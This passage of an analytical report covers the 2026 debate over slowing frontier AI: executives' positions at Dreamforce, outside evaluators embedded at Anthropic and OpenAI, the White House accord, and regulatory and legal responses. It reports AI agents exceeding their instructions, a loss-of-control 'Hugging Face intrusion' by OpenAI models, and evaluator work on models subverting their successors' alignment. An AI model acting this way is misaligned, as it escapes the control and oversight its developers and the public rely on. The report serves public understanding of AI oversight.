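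The version in 虎嗅网 is easier to defend, because Altman named both dangers on stage and had called a loss of control unacceptable the day before. He would probably agree that people are right to fear losing control, but he applied the sentence to only one of the dangers. Altman does not endorse the warning about extinction in any of the published quotations from the conversation, but a headline saying that the head of OpenAI thinks the world is right to fear AI, a week after Coxon's thread, makes it look as if he did.

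### Amodei and Huang at the conference

Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang had argued about the slowdown earlier that day, in Benioff's opening keynote. 虎嗅网 lists Huang as the last speaker, but Constantin and 钛媒体 both report that Altman spoke after the other two, so he had the chance to respond to them.

Amodei and Huang were both there partly to promote Salesforce products. Amodei's appearance accompanied an extension of Salesforce's work with Claude, and Huang's accompanied a new model that Salesforce had built on Nvidia's technology (Albertson, *AI progress and responsibility*, 2026). About 12,000 people watched the keynote (ABC7 San Francisco, *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce*, 2026).

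Amodei tried to persuade these customers that they would lose little from a slowdown. He said that even if models stopped improving that day, businesses had captured only 5% to 10% of the value of the ones they already had. The Korean report *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) also quotes the figure. It is presumably a rough guess, but the argument behind it is sound, since companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. The labs are still under pressure, though, because a customer who uses a tenth of what a model can do may still choose whichever model is best.

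Amodei also compared AI companies to carmakers. He said that if a competitor's brakes failed, a responsible company would check its own brakes, disclose more, spend more on safety and help set a standard for everyone, rather than gloat. Cooperation between countries would come after that. 虎嗅网 took the failed brakes to be OpenAI's, although Amodei did not name the company.

Altman told Benioff that Anthropic "may not have had this big high profile incident", but that he was sure it was not perfect. That was a mild description, since Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own.

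Huang agreed that safety came first but called it an engineering problem. He said a company that lacks confidence in a product should not release it, and should pace itself until it has fixed the fault. But he said the industry should "run as fast as you can". He thought that markets and existing law were enough, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

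The day before, on stage in Los Angeles, he had taken a call from President Trump and put him on speaker for about five minutes. According to 凤凰网's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), the two agreed that people were exaggerating AI's threat to human existence.

Huang's rule, "don't release it", does not stop a company from losing control of a system in its own laboratory. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. Markets and courts also punish companies only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is large enough. Huang had a particular reason to know about the intrusion because, as 钛媒体 pointed out, Nvidia had agreed on 3 September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

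Altman's position was between Huang's and Amodei's. Like Huang, he thought each company was responsible for its own safety, whatever its competitors did. But he had accepted Amodei's independent evaluators and was open to some new federal rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sided more clearly with Huang. After Altman's appearance, he wrote on X that every lab could take its own steps towards safety, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". This prediction might be true of ordinary reliability, since customers notice when a product ignores their instructions, but it is much less likely to be true of faults that appear only in systems more powerful than any now on sale.

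### Was he answering Coxon?

The main reason to think Altman was replying to Coxon is the timing. Altman spoke exactly a week after Coxon posted his thread. Benioff invited him to talk about the alarm by asking about "the past few days", and almost everyone in the room must have known about Coxon's part in it.

Some reports also mention the two men together. Constantin, citing the BBC, wrote that Altman was speaking publicly for the first time since Coxon's post went viral. Martin called the remarks Altman's "first public comments" since then. Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, attributed the conference's interest in safety to the summer's incidents and "whistle blower claims", presumably Coxon's.

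"First public comments" is wrong if it includes written ones. Altman had posted about a slowdown on 12 September and about the two dangers on 14 September, and Fortune had published its interview that morning. Martin also writes that the researcher who quit claimed AI could "kill all humans", but that was Evan Hubinger's wording, not Coxon's. More importantly, being the first comments since an event doesn't show that they were a reply to it. 凤凰网 likewise described Coxon's warning as background to the executives' dispute, without suggesting that Altman was answering it.

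Altman does not mention Coxon in the exchanges that 赵, 虎嗅网 and B.T. report, and Benioff does not ask about him by name. These reports are summaries and may omit a passing mention, but a direct reply to the most famous resignation in the industry would have made an obvious headline, and none of them describes one. Salesforce has put a recording of the conversation on YouTube, which could show whether Altman mentioned him.

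Altman had also been saying much of this before Coxon resigned, so the timing of his San Francisco remarks is weak evidence that they were a reply to Coxon. Wheatley (2026) reported his fear about concentrated power on 23 August in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* covered it two days later. Altman had discussed the need to slow down in July, and in his Bloomberg interview on 3 September he complained about how badly the industry explained itself.

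Altman had other events to respond to that were at least as urgent. Amodei had published his essay three days earlier, and Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle credits him, not Coxon, with setting off the latest debate. 赵, 정 and 虎嗅网 also trace the argument to that essay. Altman complained about companies that will be responsible only if others are. This fits Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown much better than anything Coxon wrote. Coxon had himself criticised companies for using rivals as an excuse.

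Altman could have been replying to Coxon indirectly, since Amodei's essay came only four days after Coxon's thread. But Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind, the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face intrusion, so he might have written much the same essay if Coxon had stayed.

Altman came closest to acknowledging Coxon's effect in the Fortune interview. When the interviewer mentioned "a wild week of news", he said he was "mostly grateful" that many more people were grappling with the issues, and that the world was overdue for this conversation. Coxon had done more than anyone else to start that conversation among the general public. But Altman did not say which events he meant, and the week's news also included OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem.

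Altman sounded less grateful at Dreamforce, where he said he was disappointed. 赵 took this as a complaint about how people were covering and framing the subject, while 虎嗅网 connected it to the companies' conditional promises. If 赵 is right, Altman may have been complaining about the coverage of Coxon too, but that would not show whether he thought Coxon was wrong.

### Who should make the decision?

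Whether or not Altman had Coxon in mind, the two men disagreed. Coxon objected to private companies taking this gamble on their own authority. Altman told the Dreamforce audience that the world should trust the companies to do the right thing "because it's the right thing", and because they felt "the magnitude of this".

Martin read that sentence as a request for trust. But 钛媒体 reports it alongside Altman's criticism of conditional promises, so Altman may partly have been saying that companies ought to behave well enough for people to rely on them whatever their rivals do. That reading is more modest. However, he also said "We will get it right", a prediction about his own industry that people can act on only by taking his word.

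Coxon's objection applies even if Altman is sincere, because Coxon thinks good intentions do not give a company the right to risk other people's lives. Altman's fear about concentrated power supports Coxon's objection. If people are right to fear AI companies gaining too much power, they have an equally good reason not to let those companies decide alone how much danger everyone should accept.

But Altman was asking for more than trust. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he had welcomed a federal framework for AI safety on 14 September. He told Fortune that labs needed common standards and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they competed. In 赵's account of Dreamforce, Altman said federal regulators were one reason flying is safe.

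On the day Altman spoke, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told members of Congress in Washington that the company supported part of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the House bill in July with sponsors from both parties. The part OpenAI supported would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent bodies to keep checking their protections against catastrophic risks. A body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. 钛媒体 described this as the first time OpenAI had publicly supported compulsory outside assessment under federal law.

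OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, which would also stop states from making certain AI safety rules of their own. Lehane added that the company saw no need for an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety, whereas Amodei had wanted the government's help with that. But compulsory assessment goes well beyond asking people to trust a company. Altman had said that companies should slow down or stop if safety fell behind, and OpenAI was supporting a legal constraint the same day. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) gave a popular but oversimplified reading of the conference when it reported that the industry's leaders had unanimously rejected a slowdown, and that Altman, Huang and Benioff preferred self-regulation to any legal constraint, though this is accurate about Huang.

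Altman offered to slow down if a certain condition arose, and his own company would usually be the first to judge whether it had arisen, so the opposite reading, that he had joined the campaign for a slowdown, would be equally misleading. Abril (2026), in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*, described him more cautiously as calling for more rigorous security measures.

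| | Who should slow AI down? | Are new laws needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The labs together, starting in the United States | Governments must act if the industry does not slow down together |
| Amodei | The labs together, with outside checks | Yes |
| Altman | Each lab, whatever its rivals do, if safety falls behind | Some, including compulsory outside assessment |
| Huang | Any company that lacks confidence in its own product | No |

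Coxon's and Altman's positions were closest on outside checks. An independent body with legal powers could have told the public whether OpenAI had a convincing safety case for the model it began training in August. Under the provision Lehane endorsed, such a body would report an imminent danger to the commerce secretary, and the company would no longer make the decision alone. But many of Coxon's former colleagues feared the danger would grow gradually, as each model helped build the next, and a rule about imminent risks could easily apply too late.

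Critics of the industry made Coxon's point more bluntly that week. Senator Bernie Sanders said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making decisions about AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who rarely agrees with Sanders, said that the public could not trust technology oligarchs to regulate themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that leaving the sector unregulated meant "rolling dice with immense risks".

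## Did AI development slow down, and did governments act?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that AI development had slowed. The companies whose leaders had called for pacing kept releasing more capable models and had announced no agreement to limit how fast they improved them. They did give outside evaluators access, Anthropic on fairly generous terms and OpenAI on much narrower ones. Governments held briefings, opened inquiries and collected voluntary promises, but none of these steps limited how fast companies could develop AI.

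### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic mostly kept its September promise about evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

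These terms are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, which let Anthropic block publication or remove any passage. Anthropic did neither, but when a company has a veto, readers cannot tell whether it has suppressed other, less flattering reviews.

METR's most important report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, is only a partial test of the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October, so the work began a month before Amodei's pledge and almost four weeks before Coxon resigned. METR contributed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact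 any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories for redaction Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's stated aim of not helping other developers is respectable, since publishing such details could make the race worse, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that will disagree with a company while working in its offices is probably worth having.

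Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, argued in October that reviewers need the right expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software around the model, and a good harness can let a weaker model beat a stronger one. These are serious problems for any pacing agreement. Two companies would need to agree on a measure before they could confirm that they were slowing down equally. METR measured Anthropic's progress mainly with the company's own version of a public index, while OpenAI publishes different measures.

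### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would "do the same" as Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that will work with the company.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Coxon's thread ended with a warning about runs of this kind. METR will choose its own priorities within the run, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes don't give it any influence over whether OpenAI starts a larger one.

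Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The labs hope to use each model to help align the next, so evidence of such subversion would undermine that plan.

The evaluators have been open about the considerable restrictions they face. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It cannot publish its results on that model, which will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the public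 will learn least about the most advanced models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
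| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely with approved staff; with others, only after involving OpenAI | Not described in its published terms |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information; nothing from conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |

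Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not outside oversight.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". Staff say what they think on Slack, so an evaluator who sees only documents that OpenAI has selected is less likely to come across a worry that nobody has written up.

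OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Altman had not promised a cautious beginning, though a company has good reason to be cautious when it lets outsiders near its most valuable secrets. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a later White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which he read as a sign of retreat. Altman had not kept his pledge by early December, but he still could, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

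### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a joint agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* listed the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. As signed, they have no legal force, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

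Amodei attended in person, while OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco that day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

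That criticism is a little harsh, since the accord extended a promise about outside checks from two companies to six, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later cited it when they announced their evaluators. But none of its reported terms concerns the pace of AI development, so Jensen Huang, who had argued two weeks earlier that the industry should run as fast as it could, took part without having to change his position. The accord also has no penalty for breaking it, so it does little to change a company's incentive to race.

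### What do release dates show?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two months after City AM had called Mythos 5.1 its latest advanced model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra shortly before Coxon resigned, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

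However, release dates are a poor measure of how fast a company is training new models. Each release date is the date on which training finished plus whatever delay the company chose, so for any two successive models:

gap between releases = gap between training finishes + change in delay

Suppose a company finishes one model in January and the next in May. If it holds the first for three months and the second for one, it releases them in April and June, two months apart, although it finished them four months apart. Conversely, a company that finishes a model every two months, but holds each one for two months longer than the last, will release one every four months even though its training hasn't slowed.

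Some of the models on sale in November may also reflect decisions made before the pledges. OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model than Astra two weeks before Altman endorsed pacing. Version numbers don't show whether development slowed, because the companies choose them and the step from 5.1 to 5.2 could be large or small.

Releases matter less for the dangers Coxon described, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also corrupt its successor before either is released.

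To find out whether a company had slowed down, an outsider would need to know:

- when each large training run began and ended, and how much computing power it used
- how the company's best internal model scored on the same tests from month to month, whether or not the public could use it
- how much of the research the company's own models were doing
- which runs or releases the company had delayed, and why.

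The share of research done by models bears most directly on Coxon's minimum request.

METR's investigation at Anthropic came closest to collecting such information. Lorica (2026) explained in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked at training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration it found. If that is right, limiting computing power alone would fail to address much of the acceleration that the companies said they wanted to control.

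METR's figure cannot show whether Amodei's pledge changed anything, because it covers the whole period since October 2025 and the investigation ended less than seven weeks after the pledge. If Anthropic had been improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate and then halved that rate in mid-September, the average for the whole period would have fallen only to about 1.8 by the end of October, a drop well within METR's margin of error.

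Later evidence has the same weakness. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement among public models, but because training takes time, a slowdown that began in September might not show up in public models until 2027. Regular publication of internal measures may be the best hope of an earlier answer. Later in November OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as pretraining improves. If every lab published such figures on a fixed schedule and outsiders could check them, people would have some idea whether pretraining was speeding up or slowing down.

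### Altman on accepting some harm

Three weeks after endorsing Amodei's call, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reported the interview on 5 October in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Altman said he would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected the good that people did with AI to greatly outweigh the harm. But he drew the line at the gravest dangers, such as losing control of AI in a serious way.

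Most people already accept this kind of trade for cars and medicines, so the remark is less shocking than the headline. It also fits what Altman had said in September, when he called some accidents unavoidable and a loss of control unacceptable. But the two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart. The Hugging Face intrusion happened because OpenAI had temporarily lost control of its models, though it might seem tolerable because it was a hack that did little damage. If companies count each small loss of control among the "bad things" they tolerate, they may miss the warnings that are supposed to prevent a large one.

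Altman also told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation. He described the view that AI is too dangerous for more than one lab to control, and that this lab would distribute the benefits to everyone else. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced systems.

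The reply addresses the worry that regulation would burden small developers and keep ordinary people away from AI. It does less to address the worry that the rules would help today's leaders, because a newcomer competing with Anthropic would have to build a frontier model and then meet the same requirements as a company with far more money. But Altman was arguing against giving AI to a single company, and Amodei's proposal was much more modest. He had proposed putting evaluators inside every frontier lab and setting common limits on all of them.

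### What governments did, and why

Much of what governments did that autumn had little to do with Coxon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, the inquiry had begun over the summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Coxon's warning probably didn't cause the inquiry, which was likely already under way, but it may have made the agency keener to pursue it.

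The inquiry constrains companies more than the accord does, because a company cannot simply decline a subpoena. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. But the FTC was using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it might punish a company for misleading customers about its safeguards, which is different from deciding how quickly the company may train its next model.

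Coxon's warning immediately affected what members of Congress said, but had much less effect on the bills before them. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before he resigned, and the FRONTIER Act dated from July. On 15 September, the House science committee held a briefing on loss-of-control incidents with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, EconoTimes reported. It covered the summer's intrusions, but was bound to attract more interest a week after Coxon's thread than it would have in August.

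City AM asked the British government about reports that Anthropic had not given the country's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the "best-resourced security institute globally" and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. The spokesperson also said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone", which is close to Darren Jones's argument for a treaty, but did not endorse one. By November the institute was testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2.

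Neither Trump nor the Chinese authorities were responding mainly to Coxon. Trump dismissed the idea of pacing after Amodei had proposed it, and China's commerce ministry attacked the parts of Amodei's essay about keeping China behind. An appeal for restraint from Coxon alone, without the demand for tighter export controls, might have been harder for Beijing to reject as a Cold War tactic, but it would also have been easier to ignore.

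| Response | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July | Earlier concerns about frontier AI |
| FTC inquiry | From the summer | Possible consumer protection violations |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Early September | Earlier concerns; introduced before Coxon resigned |
| Statements by Trahan and Cruz, and Sanders's briefing for senators | After 8 September | Coxon's warning |
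| Jones's call for a treaty | 9 September | Coxon's warning and Hubinger's reply |
| Cabinet Office comment | About 9 September | Britain's lack of early access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Trump's and China's rejections of pacing | From mid-September | Amodei's essay |
| House science committee briefing | 15 September | The summer's loss-of-control incidents |
| White House accord | 29 September | Probably the incidents and the pacing debate together |

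The last row is the hardest to judge. The accord followed three weeks of alarm that Coxon did much to start, but also several break-ins, an appeal from a leading chief executive and growing anger about data centres. Сизов reports that new cases of agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. Trump might have wanted some promise of safety from the industry even if Coxon had kept his job.

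The strongest new evidence in November was METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reported that the finding led to new calls for rules against recursive self-improvement. A measurement gives lawmakers something more definite to regulate than reports of researchers' private fears.

### A lawsuit and a statement

On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

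The lawsuit makes clever use of the companies' candour, because a chief executive who has told the public that the danger is real can't easily tell a court that it is imaginary. But the plaintiffs still have a hard case. California generally requires private parties who sue under its unfair competition law to show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry. Unfortunately, the lawsuit may also lead company lawyers to advise executives and researchers to say less about the risks. Coxon had complained that they already chose their words too carefully.

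The second campaign targeted Anthropic alone. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center objected mainly that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web noted that the statement came before Anthropic's planned share sale. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

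The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Pinker has long doubted that AI threatens human survival, while Tegmark has campaigned for years on the belief that it does. Signatories could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings whether or not they believed those warnings, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people share Coxon's fear.

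The central charge is fair but incomplete. Amodei had acknowledged that recursive self-improvement was starting at Anthropic, and METR found that the company's progress was accelerating. But OpenAI was openly pursuing the same goal and had given its evaluators less access, so singling out Anthropic is odd unless the point is to hold it to its own higher standards. Even Coxon had called Anthropic much more responsible than OpenAI, though he could consistently have agreed with the statement too, since being more responsible does not make a company safe.

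At the end of November, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had made commercial sacrifices for its mission, which could serve as a reply whether or not he meant it as one. The claim defends the company's motives, but its only explanation of how a lab can warn against self-improving AI and keep developing it without adding to the danger is the familiar argument that someone worse would otherwise get there first.

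### Public opinion and Coxon's later work

The public became more hostile to the AI industry in 2026, but Coxon probably had little to do with it. American opinion had turned against data centres months before he resigned. September's Reuters/Ipsos survey covered construction and electricity, so it cannot show whether more people had come to fear extinction.

On 3 November, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted in 10 states. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents had cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes could slow AI development slightly by making it harder to find places to build. If so, local worries about electricity and water will have limited the industry's construction that autumn more than the fear of human extinction did. To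 measure the effect of Coxon's warning on public opinion, a pollster would have to ask similar groups of people the same question about extinction before and after 8 September.

In October, Coxon proposed rules for frontier AI in New York City. Four AI companies, including OpenAI, were due to testify under oath before the City Council on 5 October. A city has little power over a training run in another state, but executives have to be more careful about what they leave out under oath than in a press interview.
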